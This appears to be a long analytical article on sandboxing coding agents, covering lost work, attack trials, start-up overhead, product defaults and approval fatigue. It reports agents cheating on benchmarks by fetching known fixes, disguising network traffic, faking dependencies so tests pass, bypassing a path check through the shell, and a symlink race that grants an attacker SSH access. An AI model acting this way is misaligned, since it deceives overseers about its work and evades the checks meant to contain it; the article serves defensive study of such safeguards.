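One task requires building CompCert, a C compiler. In 100 runs at each level with GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, the success rate stayed near 84%, but the median cost of a run almost tripled. When a route was blocked, the agent typically assembled the tools it needed another way. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least of any model, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%.

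Network limits seem to interfere with agents' work more often than file limits do. Of the 2,051 trials at the strictest level with complete records of blocked actions, 500 had a network block and 158 had a file block. Trials with network blocks averaged 10.5 each, partly because package installers retry automatically. File blocks never repeated within a trial.

File limits made more tasks impossible than network limits did. Seven tasks had no solution under the strictest policy. Six of them required the agent to write in system directories such as `/usr/local/bin`, and the other failed solely because of the network limits. Ordinary users can't normally write in those directories either, so a workspace sandbox on a developer's machine would seldom block more tasks for that reason.

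The drop in completed work was also fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On 32 others, where the reference solution failed but another solution existed, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could do a similar check before enabling a sandbox by running its normal build and test commands inside it. If they work, the agent will probably complete almost as much work as before, and if they don't, the failures show which directories or hosts to allow.

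#### Telling the agent about its limits

The agents in *Permission Denied* received no warning about the restrictions. A written explanation might have helped, as clearer error messages did at Cursor, but written rules can also have drawbacks.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a file of security rules, without a sandbox, on four coding agents. The share of hidden tests that Codex's code passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when the file was present, while the other three agents' results changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex passed every test when a neutral file replaced the rules, so the content of the rules seems to have caused the drop. The written rules reduced Codex's completed work more than the full set of enforced restrictions reduced any agent's in *Permission Denied*, although the tasks were different.

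### Repeated trials of a few attacks

The fall in attack success against Codex from 100% to 0% is based on 40 checks, consisting of four attacks repeated ten times each. The repetition makes it very likely that the sandbox reliably stops those four, but provides little evidence about other attacks. The network results come from only two tasks. The trials also used the same attacks with the defence on and off, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to it.

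Using one model keeps the comparison fair, but it makes the absolute figures hard to apply to other models. GLM-5.2 carried out almost every planted file instruction when path restriction was off. If a model refused more of these instructions, the sandbox would have fewer attacks to stop, and a model that handled blocked commands better might lose less work.

Success rates also depend on which harness a model runs in. In *Permission Denied*, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of the tasks in Codex without restrictions but 34.5% in Grok Build, the harness made by xAI. Codex and Claude Code may therefore behave differently with GLM-5.2 than with the models their makers designed them around. *Permission Denied* also tested GLM-5.2 in a harness called Terminus-2, where its success rate fell from 73.4% to 59.6% as an ordinary user and 55.8% at the strictest level. That roughly matches the average for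 the twelve pairs, so nothing there suggests that GLM-5.2 handles restrictions unusually badly.

Zhu and colleagues simulate the servers, registries and attackers in their trials inside containers. A real project may also use private packages, a company login or a test database on another machine, and a network limit could interrupt work by blocking any of these. A proper test would use developers' own projects, with the whole sandbox on or off, and measure both attack success and completed work. Neither study does this. Zhu and colleagues test the limits separately, and *Permission Denied* combines them but does not measure attacks.

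### When a lower score is an improvement

A sandbox can also lower an agent's score by preventing it from cheating. In many benchmarks, agents fix old bugs in public projects, so the correct fix is often online or in the project's later history, where an agent with full access may find it.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) audited 60 trials on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In the default setting, the agent cheated in 19 of them, which raised its success rate from 50.0% to 65.0%. The audit found no cheating after the researchers removed the project history and blocked outgoing traffic. In a naive on-and-off comparison, those 15 points would have looked like a drop in performance caused by the sandbox. Because both changes happened together, the result doesn't show how much cheating the network block alone prevented.

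The problem can be much smaller with a different model and set-up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with an open network and found that it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs. In 25 of those runs, it downloaded the repository the task came from. A locked network prevented all of this and also blocked a request that a Gemini agent had disguised as traffic to its model provider.

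But blocking downloads encouraged a different kind of false success. When some agents could not download a dependency, they built a fake one outside the files they were supposed to submit. Their code passed its tests in the sandbox but failed when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* retested it in a clean container without the fake. A developer who lets an agent work offline should therefore rerun the tests in a clean environment with the real packages.

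## Timing measurements: start-up delay, throughput and memory

A sandbox can slow down even the commands it allows. Setting up the restrictions delays the start of each command, and some designs also check individual operations, such as opening a file or a connection, while the command runs. The restrictions may lower throughput, the amount of work a program completes per second over a long run. A sandbox can also use extra memory or disk space. A design may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a single figure for "overhead" can mislead.

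### Starting a confined command

Wang and Zheng (2026) compared Sandlock, a Linux sandbox they built for coding agents, with Docker on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U and 8 GB of memory. They timed `/bin/echo`, which prints a line and exits, so start-up made up nearly all of the time. The median over 20 runs was about 6 ms in Sandlock, about 5 ms more than without a sandbox. Running the command in a new Docker container took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock, or roughly 264 ms.

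Those tests did not include bubblewrap, which Codex and Claude Code use on Linux. A feature comparison in the same paper lists about 30 ms for bubblewrap and a similar tool, Firejail, but Wang and Zheng don't explain where the number comes from.

Commey measured the delay that a macOS Seatbelt profile adds by itself on an Apple M6 with 24 GB of memory. The profile added 4.0 ms to `echo` and 5.1 ms to `git status`. The complete system, which includes a broker that carries out requests on the agent's behalf, added 8.5 ms to `echo`, 9.5 ms to `git status` and 18.4 ms to a Python program (from 8.0 to 26.4 ms). Commey attributes Python's larger delay to the many paths it looks up at start-up, each of which the kernel checks against the profile, but did not measure that step separately.

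#### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

*Nanvix* (2026) timed first starts of software that cloud companies use to isolate customers' code, using a 20-core Intel Xeon server. A plain Linux process took a median of 3.3 ms and gVisor took 161 ms, although one gVisor start in a hundred took more than a second. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud uses to run small virtual machines, took 1,055 ms.

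Other sources give much lower figures for Firecracker. Wang and Zheng list about 100 ms, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts its boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The difference may depend on whether timing ends when the kernel has booted or when the application is ready, which is what matters to a developer waiting for a command.

The slowest start is one that has to download the container image first. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) fetched an image containing three Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) over a 1 Gbit/s connection, with nothing stored locally. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Later starts on the same computer skip the download but still have to load the packages. Loading one of these packages from a shared image took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even with its code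 compiled in advance. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a program's memory with the package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

These start-up figures don't measure how long gVisor or a small virtual machine takes to compile a program or run a test suite. Wang and Zheng expect gVisor to slow build tools because its own kernel handles the tools' system calls, but they did not time any build tools.

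### Kernel rules and a supervisor

Sandlock starts quickly partly because it leaves most decisions to the kernel. If a restriction is known before the command starts, such as which directories the command may write to, Sandlock turns it into a Landlock rule or a seccomp filter. The kernel then applies it without involving another program.

Some answers depend on what the command does later. For these, Sandlock uses a feature of seccomp that pauses a system call and notifies another process, here a supervisor outside the sandbox. Suppose the policy allows connections to one package registry:

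1. The command asks the kernel to connect to an address. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory and compares the copy with the allowed addresses. Sandlock looked these up when the command started, so changing the domain's records afterwards has no effect.
3. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself on a duplicate of the command's socket, using the address it checked.
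4. The command continues with a connected socket, or gets an error if the supervisor refused.

Sandlock's supervisor makes the connection itself because, if it only approved the call and let the kernel continue, another thread could change the address in between. Making the connection takes time, and under a policy of this kind the supervisor also handles each message the command sends. With both programs sandboxed, the median round trip for a 256-byte message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That is negligible beside a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but a test suite that made 100,000 small database queries one after another would take about 3.5 seconds longer.

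Commey's broker is much slower per operation, with a median of 4.0 ms for a request that does nothing. Authentication takes about 3.6 ms of this, mostly to save a record of the request to disk so that nobody can replay it after a restart. Reading a 4 KB file takes 11 microseconds directly and 4.0 ms through the broker, which can handle about 200 such reads a second from one agent. Reading a whole repository file by file would therefore be slow. A search program started by the broker avoids the delay on each file because it reads the workspace directly under its Seatbelt profile.

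### Throughput on a database and on real builds

Wang and Zheng measured throughput with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Fifty clients sent 100,000 requests. Under Sandlock, Redis handled 75,200 writes a second, compared with 75,500 without it, and 74,200 reads, compared with 73,900. These differences are within the variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its rate without a sandbox, and its slowest 1% of requests took about three times as long.

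Redis starts once and then answers requests from memory, which is not much like a coding agent's work. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that tests took up 73% of shell-command time for an agent running Claude Haiku and 45% for one running GLM. Package installation took about 10%. Tests and installations can open thousands of files and start many short-lived processes, so even a small delay on each file or process could add up. Wang and Zheng confirmed that `make`, Node.js and the test program pytest worked under Sandlock, but did not time them. The Redis test also used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it put little load on the supervisor.

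*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested a narrower operation, allocating memory. gVisor was slower than an ordinary container even before competing programs were added, because it has to translate memory addresses twice. As up to seven competing programs were added, performance fell on the plain host, in the container and under gVisor. Firecracker's performance stayed steady because its virtual machine had reserved its memory at the start. Reserving memory this way is useful on a server with many customers, but less attractive on a laptop, where the developer's browser and editor need the memory too.

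### Copy-on-write workspaces

A copy-on-write workspace makes an agent's changes to the project provisional. When a command first changes a file, the system saves the new version elsewhere and leaves the original unchanged. If the command reads the file again, it gets the new version.

Suppose an agent runs a clean-up script that deletes half the source code. The files are gone inside the sandbox, but the developer's copies are still there. When the sandbox exits, Sandlock can commit the changes to the real project, discard them or keep them separately for inspection. It can also do a dry run, which shows the changes without applying them. Sandlock captures only changes to files, so it can't reverse an upload or restore a deleted cloud database.

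By default, Sandlock's supervisor intercepts each operation that opens, deletes or renames a file and redirects it. It also merges the two versions of a directory when a program lists it. Wang and Zheng give no timings for this method. They offer a second one, a file system called BranchFS, which avoids calling the supervisor for every file operation.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested BranchFS on work that Redis leaves out. The test involved building the Linux kernel, applying a series of patches, rebuilding after each one and committing the results, on a server with a 16-core AMD EPYC processor, 128 GB of memory and an SSD. The first build took 20 seconds on ext4, Linux's usual file system. It took over two minutes longer on BranchFS, or at least seven times as long in total, and a bug then stopped BranchFS from continuing. BranchFS runs outside the kernel, so each file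 operation requires extra switching between the kernel and BranchFS.

Copy-on-write can be faster than that. YoloFS, the paper's own design, took about as long as ext4 over the whole sequence, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, the version built into Linux, took 18% longer than YoloFS. YoloFS is faster partly because it renames a file by changing a table entry, whereas OverlayFS copies the file's contents. But YoloFS runs as part of the kernel, so installing it is more involved than running Sandlock, which needs no administrator rights.

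#### Disk and memory

Disk use depends on how much the system copies. If an agent changes one line of a 1 GB file, a copy-on-write layer on ext4 duplicates the whole file. *DeltaBox* (2026) uses XFS, another Linux file system, with an option that lets two files share data, so the same edit duplicates only the 4 KB blocks it touches. Many teams instead give each agent its own Git worktree, a separate checkout of the project. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that this duplicates every file in the working tree, including those the agent never changes.

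Memory snapshots also trade disk space for speed. Sivaraman and colleagues calculated that serving 90% of 9,325 scripts from snapshots with exactly the right packages would take 1,306 snapshots and 351 GB. Their system needs far less space because scripts share snapshots and load any missing packages from disk.

There is little evidence on memory use. Neither Wang and Zheng nor Commey reports how much memory their sandboxes use, and Haugland gave no memory figure for the virtual machines that Cursor rejected. A workspace sandbox probably uses much less memory than a virtual machine because it needs no second kernel.

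Sandlock can limit a command's memory, but it counts the address space the command requests rather than the memory it uses. A program that reserves far more than it uses could therefore hit the limit early.

### What 300 commands would cost

Wang and Zheng expect an agent to run dozens of commands a minute at times. At 30 a minute, 300 commands is ten minutes of work, which is a realistic length, since *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that coding tasks in one small agent often exceeded ten minutes. Multiplying the measured delays by 300 gives:

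| How each command starts | Time per command | Time for 300 | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt profile alone | 4.0 to 5.1 ms added | 1.2 to 1.5 s | Apple M6 |
| Sandlock | About 5 ms added | About 1.5 s | AMD Ryzen 5 5500U |
| Commey's full system | 8.5 to 18.4 ms added | 2.6 to 5.5 s | Apple M6 |
| New gVisor sandbox | 161 ms in total | About 48 s | Intel Xeon |
| New Docker container | About 264 ms in total | About 79 s | AMD Ryzen 5 5500U |
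| New Firecracker virtual machine | 1,055 ms in total | Over 5 minutes | Intel Xeon |

The rows come from different computers and programs, so small differences between them mean nothing. If the unexplained figure of 30 ms for bubblewrap is right, bubblewrap would add about 9 seconds.

The process-level sandboxes therefore add less than 1% to ten minutes of work, and the new Docker containers add about 13%. A harness can avoid most of the Docker delay by starting one container and running every command inside it. Changes that one command makes to the container then remain for the next, which developers usually want.

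A single start can still cause a noticeable delay. *AgentCgroup* found that initialization took 31% to 48% of total task time, though this included launching the agent as well as the container.

The choice matters more for longer tasks. *TomasuLLM* (2026) counted between 301 and 7,677 tool actions in each of 18 tasks from a benchmark of long projects. If all 7,677 were commands, Commey's system would add at most two and a half minutes, while starting a new Docker container for each would add about 34 minutes.

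### Large projects, Windows and blocked commands

`echo` takes the same time in any repository, but some sandboxes take longer to prepare in larger projects. Cursor's Linux sandbox searches for ignored files, which Haugland says is its slowest step, and Codex searches for files that match a pattern. Commey's broker checks the workspace for files with more than one name before it starts a program, which Commey notes takes longer with more files. The only timings for it come from one small Python project. A company with a million files in one repository could see much longer delays than those in the table, so it should time the sandbox there before enabling it for everyone.

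Virtual machines have a related problem, because the project has to be shared with a separate operating system. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 7 of 33 current and former sandbox users said that sharing files between the sandbox and their computer was hard or slow. The question did not separate "hard" from "slow", and Prasakis compared the available tools by their features but did not time them.

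Wiesen gave no timings for the slow changes to access lists on Windows. The Linux figures may not apply to WSL2, particularly when the project's files are in the Windows file system.

Blocked commands probably waste more time than any of these start-up delays, at least on small projects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested agents on 112 simple file operations, some outside the project. Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per operation and Claude Code averaged 1.0. The extra calls were reruns of commands that Codex's sandbox had blocked.

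An extra call can mean another wait for the model. Coding tasks in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) averaged 21.5 to 95.4 seconds and 7 to 37 rounds of model calls and tool use, or roughly 3 seconds a round. One wasted round takes about as long as starting 500 or 600 commands in Sandlock.

Waiting for approval can take longer still. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed about 184,000 shell commands that Codex had run for its users. The commands ran for 34 hours in total, and delays between the agent's requests and the results added another 64 hours. The median delay was 0.16 seconds, but the longest 1% lasted more than 8.6 seconds. *TraceLab* does not separate the causes, which could include starting the shell, but suggests that approvals account for the longest delays.

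## Product surveys: which defences exist and which are on by default

A sandbox's benefits and drawbacks affect developers only if their coding agent has one and it is switched on. Zhu and colleagues carried out the widest survey of what products offer, in the same study as the on-and-off trials. They rated ten defences in each of 40 coding-agent products, using material collected up to 31 August 2026. Of the 400 combinations of product and defence, they confirmed that the defence existed in 205 and was absent in 83, and could not determine the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed defences, 109 were opt-in.

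These totals give little information about workspace sandboxes because "sandbox" is not one of the ten categories. Zhu and colleagues classified each product's sandbox by the checks it enforces. Path restriction limits which files an agent can read or change, and network isolation blocks outgoing connections or allows only listed domains. The other eight categories are auto-approve, lists of allowed commands, lists of forbidden commands, permissions for MCP servers, filters for prompt injection, read-only mode, audit logging and project trust, which decides whether the agent loads settings that come with a repository.

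Auto-approve removes protection, so leaving it off is safer, and 26 of the 30 confirmed auto-approve modes are opt-in. Audit logging only records what an agent did. Without these two categories, 81 of 153 defences (53%) are opt-in, which is close to the overall share. The share varies widely by category, however. Of the 31 read-only modes, 30 are opt-in, which makes sense because they stop a coding agent from editing code, whereas 22 of the 29 sets of MCP permissions are on by default.

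### How the raters decided

Two researchers and three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2) rated every combination independently. They used official documentation, command-line help and any source code that Zhu and colleagues had collected. Each rater chose one of five answers: on by default with no off switch, on by default with an off switch, opt-in, absent, or unknown. "Default" meant the state after a clean installation, before the user changed anything.

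At least three of the five raters agreed in 382 cases, and the two researchers settled the other 18 with a third researcher. The models had to cite specific lines for every definite rating. They were also not allowed to rate a defence as absent just because the documentation did not mention it, which makes the 83 "absent" ratings more credible but leaves more cases unresolved.

Some majorities were narrow. For path restriction in Aider, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal, three raters chose "on by default with an off switch", one chose "absent" and one chose "unknown". When both researchers gave a definite answer, they usually agreed, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But both did so in only 192 of the 400 cases. The score excludes "unknown" ratings, so it doesn't measure how often the researchers disagreed about whether the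 evidence was good enough to give an answer.

### File limits are usually on, network limits usually off

The paper prints every rater's vote. Counting the majorities for the two relevant categories gives:

| Rating | Path restriction | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, no off switch | 6 products | 0 |
| On by default, with an off switch | 8 | 4 |
| Opt-in | 4 | 11 |
| Absent | 8 | 16 |
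| Unresolved | 14 | 9 |

OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, counts as unresolved in both columns because its raters reached no majority.

Path restriction was on by default in 14 of the 18 products that had it, but network isolation was on by default in only 4 of the 15 that had it. Product makers may be trying to avoid broken package installations, since network isolation reduced the amount of work agents completed in the trials far more than path restriction did.

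Only Codex, Cursor, Zed and the terminal agent Open Interpreter had network isolation on by default. All but Cursor also had path restriction on by default, so three of the 40 products had confirmed defaults that limited both files and the network. An agent with only one of these limits can often get around it.

Cursor is probably a fourth. Four of the five raters found too little evidence about its path restriction, although Haugland's engineering article from February describes the file limits in detail. Zhu and colleagues collected official documentation, which may not have included that article.

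Path restriction was unresolved in 12 of the 13 closed-source products, including Windsurf and Devin, and opt-in in the other, Warp. The finding that file limits are usually on is therefore almost entirely about open-source products. Across all ten defences, 53% of the ratings for closed-source products were unresolved, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

The survey also counts each product once, however many people use it. An open-source agent needed only 1,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, to qualify. Four of the 40 products turn on network isolation by default, but the share of developers who start with it on may differ from a tenth.

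### Path checks and operating-system sandboxes

*Harness Engineering* examined the source code of eleven systems at their July 2026 releases. Seven of them are also among the 40 products, which helps show what a "path restriction" rating can mean:

| Product | Path restriction (Zhu and colleagues) | Network isolation (Zhu and colleagues) | Isolation found in the source code (*Harness Engineering*) |
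|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On by default | On by default | Own sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Claude Code | On by default | Opt-in | Opt-in sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | On by default, no off switch | Opt-in | Own sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows |
| OpenHands | Unresolved | Unresolved | Docker and other separate workspaces |
| OpenCode | On by default | Absent | None |
| Aider | On by default | Absent | None |
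| Pi | Absent | Absent | None built in; available through extensions |

OpenCode and Aider have path restriction on by default but no operating-system isolation. Zhu and colleagues count checks that the harness makes before an action as path restriction too. OpenCode, for instance, parses each shell command and looks for file paths in commands that handle files. By default it allows actions inside the project and asks the user before a command touches a path outside it. Like other checks on a command's text, this would miss a Python script that deletes a folder in the home directory.

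The word "sandbox" can also mislead anyone searching source code. OpenCode's code uses it for Git worktrees, which do not restrict what an agent's commands can do.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compared Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code, and found that only Gemini CLI's file tool still checked the path in the mode that bypasses approvals. This check can't be turned off, but the model got around it by using the shell in all five runs. This may explain why 95% of attack checks still succeeded against Gemini CLI in the path-restriction trials.

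*Ring-0 by Default* also found that Codex and Claude Code both protected the path in their default modes, Codex with its sandbox and Claude Code with an approval prompt. A survey could fairly describe both as protected by default, although Claude Code's protection depends on how the user answers the prompt.

Surveys of source code also depend on access to it. In July 2026 *Harness Engineering* used a circulated copy of Claude Code's source, and Zhu and colleagues used an unofficial copy that someone had recovered from a published package. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, excluded Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf because their makers had not published the source. A survey limited to open-source agents would therefore miss some of the best-known products.

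### Leaving isolation to a container or an extension

Large coding agents don't always have their own sandboxes. The first edition of *Harness Engineering*, from April 2026, found that the two largest systems it examined were also the only two with their own sandboxes for all three operating systems, which suggested that sandboxing might come with size. The July edition added Hermes, with about 642,000 lines of code, and OpenCode, with about 578,000. Neither has operating-system isolation of its own, so the developers of large agents evidently have different priorities.

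Hermes, made by Nous Research, can run commands directly on the user's computer or send them to one of five other places, including Docker, a remote machine and a cloud sandbox. For commands run directly on the user's computer, it relies on rules about the command text. It blocks twelve patterns, such as `rm -rf /`, even when the user has turned off approvals. In a container, Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands, but restores them if the user gives the container access to a folder on the host, where a command could destroy real files. Two users of the same version can therefore have very different protection, and neither setup is a workspace sandbox built into the product.

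OpenHands also uses containers. *Harness Engineering* reports that OpenHands workspaces isolate processes, files and the network, but the survey of 40 products treats both file and network isolation as unresolved.

Pi's developers chose not to include a sandbox. They argue in its documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This objection is reasonable for checks that the agent's process could bypass, but weaker for limits that the kernel enforces on a separate command. Users can add isolation through extensions, including one based on Anthropic's sandbox software and another that uses a small virtual machine. A rating of "absent" is therefore accurate for Pi as installed, but not necessarily for a cautious user's setup.

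### Opting in to Claude Code's sandbox

According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, users turn on Claude Code's sandbox by typing `/sandbox` and choosing a mode. One mode runs sandboxed commands without approval prompts, and the other keeps the usual prompts. The sandbox requires no installation on macOS, but Linux and WSL2 users must install bubblewrap and socat, then restart Claude Code.

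The `/sandbox` command saves the user's choice in the current project's local settings, so it doesn't apply to other projects. Those settings stay out of Git, so a colleague who clones the project doesn't inherit the choice. To turn on the sandbox for every project, the user has to set `sandbox.enabled` to `true` in `~/.claude/settings.json`.

The sandbox appears to have stayed opt-in after June. The survey's August ratings list Claude Code's network isolation as opt-in, and *Ring-0 by Default*, published in October, found that an approval prompt was the barrier in default mode.

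Claude Code's sandbox is opt-in, but an administrator can turn it on for every developer in a company through managed settings, which individual users can't override. Developers can still exempt commands from the sandbox, including those the company most wants to restrict, because Claude Code combines the company's list of exempt commands with theirs and has no setting to prevent this.

Users may also turn off a sandbox that is on by default. Codex users can do so with one setting, and OpenAI said most of the reported GPT-5.6 file deletions had happened in full access mode. Readers can't tell from product documentation how many users turn a sandbox on or off. Claude Code users may not know whether their sandbox is running, because by default Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Zhu and colleagues recommend that products display the security settings in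 effect, which would at least let users check their own machines.

### Zed turns its sandbox on for everyone

Zed has sandboxed its agent's terminal and fetch tools by default since version 1.14. The agent needs permission to write outside the project or use the network, and it can't request write access to `.git`. Zed's developers describe the sandbox as a middle ground between approving every action by hand and letting an agent do anything.

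Zed turns sandboxing on by default for all users, but not all of them are protected. On Windows, it supports sandboxing only for shells that run in WSL. On Linux, it needs a working copy of bubblewrap without the setuid bit, a file setting that makes a program run with its owner's rights.

Zed's default sandboxing also doesn't cover other companies' agents that a user connects to Zed. If a connected agent's own sandbox is opt-in, a developer could wrongly assume that Zed's default protects that agent. Even Zed's own agent has an edit tool that works outside the sandbox.

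A survey that records defaults doesn't measure how well a sandbox withstands an attack. Zed's developers give an example in which an agent can already write to `/foo`, and a compromised agent uses this to gain access to the user's home directory:

1. The agent asks for write access to `/foo/bar`. The user is likely to agree, because the agent already has access to the directory above it.
2. Just after the user clicks "allow", a second agent replaces `/foo/bar` with a link to `/home/alice`.
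3. A careless sandbox passes the approved path to bubblewrap, which follows the link and makes Alice's home directory writable.
4. The first agent adds the attacker's key to Alice's list of trusted SSH keys, so the attacker can log in to her computer.

The second step has to happen within a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the change and refuses to run the command. Another product with the same default could miss the attack and still get the same rating as Zed.

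### What people put in their OpenClaw settings

Configuration files can show people's choices in more detail. For *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 for public configuration files from OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that people run on their own machines and control through messaging services. OpenClaw can run shell commands, but its users aren't necessarily programmers, and many of its tasks don't involve code.

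The search found 104 files in 88 repositories. After removing duplicates and files that their program could not read, Zhang and colleagues had 82 left. None had the sandbox on:

| Files | Number | Sandbox on | Limits on running commands | Login required for the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
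| All readable files | 82 | 0 | 3 | 51 |

The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that receives messages and passes them to the agent. Most of the users who published backups had protected access to it, so they had given security some thought. But a login only controls who can send the agent requests, not what the agent's commands can do.

None of the 82 files had the sandbox on, but many were templates, which show recommendations rather than actual use. The 36 backups and 14 active deployments are better evidence of use. Zhang and colleagues calculate that up to 9.7% of the wider group of backups could have had the sandbox on without any appearing in the sample. The same calculation for active deployments gives a limit of about 23%.

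Even those limits assume a random sample, but this one included only settings that people had put on GitHub. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances, and people who publish their settings may differ from those who keep them private. Careful administrators might be more likely to use a sandbox and less likely to publish their settings, in which case the sample would understate sandbox use. It could also overstate it, since people who back up their settings in Git may be more technically experienced than most users.

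The count also depends on the `tools.sandbox` setting. Zhang and colleagues say it runs OpenClaw's tools in a Docker container, but *Harness Engineering* lists OpenClaw as having no sandbox. The two studies evidently examined the product differently, and the search could have missed a sandbox configured another way.

The table also counts the seven Docker templates as having no sandbox, although they are presumably meant to run the whole of OpenClaw in a container, which would separate it from much of the host computer even with `tools.sandbox` off. Some of the other files may come from agents running on a virtual machine or a spare computer, which a configuration file wouldn't necessarily show.

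## Usage figures: approval prompts and the share of work that runs sandboxed

Configuration files show the settings people saved, but not how their agents then behaved. The companies that make the agents have that information, and Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have each published a few numbers, generally in articles promoting a feature and without the underlying data.

### Fewer prompts and fewer stops

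When Anthropic launched Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it said that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic's May 2026 article on containing Claude repeats the figure but leaves out that it came from internal use, so a reader could mistake it for a result from customers.

In February 2026 Haugland reported that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. It would be wrong to conclude that Cursor's sandbox works half as well:

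| | Anthropic's 84% | Cursor's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | Cursor |
| Users | Anthropic's staff | Unknown |
| Event | A permission prompt | An agent stopping |
| Comparison | Claude Code without the sandbox | Unsandboxed agents with unknown settings |
| Number of users and period | Unknown | Unknown |

The whole difference could come from how often each tool asked for approval without the sandbox. Claude Code asked before most commands and edits, except for a few harmless commands such as `echo`. Cursor's users could already let an agent run some or all commands without asking.

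Suppose an agent runs 100 commands, and 16 of them need more access than the sandbox allows. If the harness would otherwise prompt for approval of every command, the sandbox cuts the prompts from 100 to 16, or by 84%. If the user's allowlist already covers 73 of the harmless commands, the same sandbox cuts the prompts for the same work from 27 to 16, or by 41%.

Haugland also doesn't say whether Cursor assigned users to the two groups at random. If users chose for themselves, those with the sandbox on may have been doing different work.

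Neither figure measures prevented harm. A mode that skips every prompt would reduce prompts by 100% and prevent nothing.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Anthropic says that it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch and that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively, but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

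An approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users read requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refuses only those 10 approves 99.0%, and one who accepts every request unread approves 100%. Real users also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task, so the rate may depend more on how often the agent proposes something unwanted than on how carefully users read.

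Some evidence suggests that dangerous requests are rare. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, reported by Trębacz and colleagues, an automated reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a test of the company's own classifier used only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Neither number gives a true rate, since the reviewer misses some dangerous requests and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it searched.

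Users may also read a request without understanding it, because the prompt shows the command but not its effects. Of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected, 105 involved a failure of user review. Auto-approve contributed to 80 of these and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. Because the paper counts reports of trouble, it can't show how often ordinary approvals go wrong.

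#### Planting a dangerous command

To tell whether users approve requests out of inattention or because the requests are legitimate, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous. They could have independent experts grade a random sample of approved requests, or plant a dangerous request and see whether users refuse it. They could then ask users what they thought the command would do, to distinguish those who didn't read it from those who didn't understand it.

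Anthropic reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is much better evidence of poor review than the 93% or 97%. It probably overstates the problem, though, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default.

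Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The later decline is also less certain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. Someone who clicks quickly would reach 50 prompts sooner and might have missed the command anyway.

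Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of permission requests. Users do sometimes object, then, but plans are open to revision, and rejecting one may just mean that the user wants a different design.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the paper considers probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behaviour. The paper also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

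### A third of requests on supported platforms

Haugland also reported in February 2026 that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with Cursor's sandbox. Companies rarely publish this kind of figure, but this one is easy to misread.

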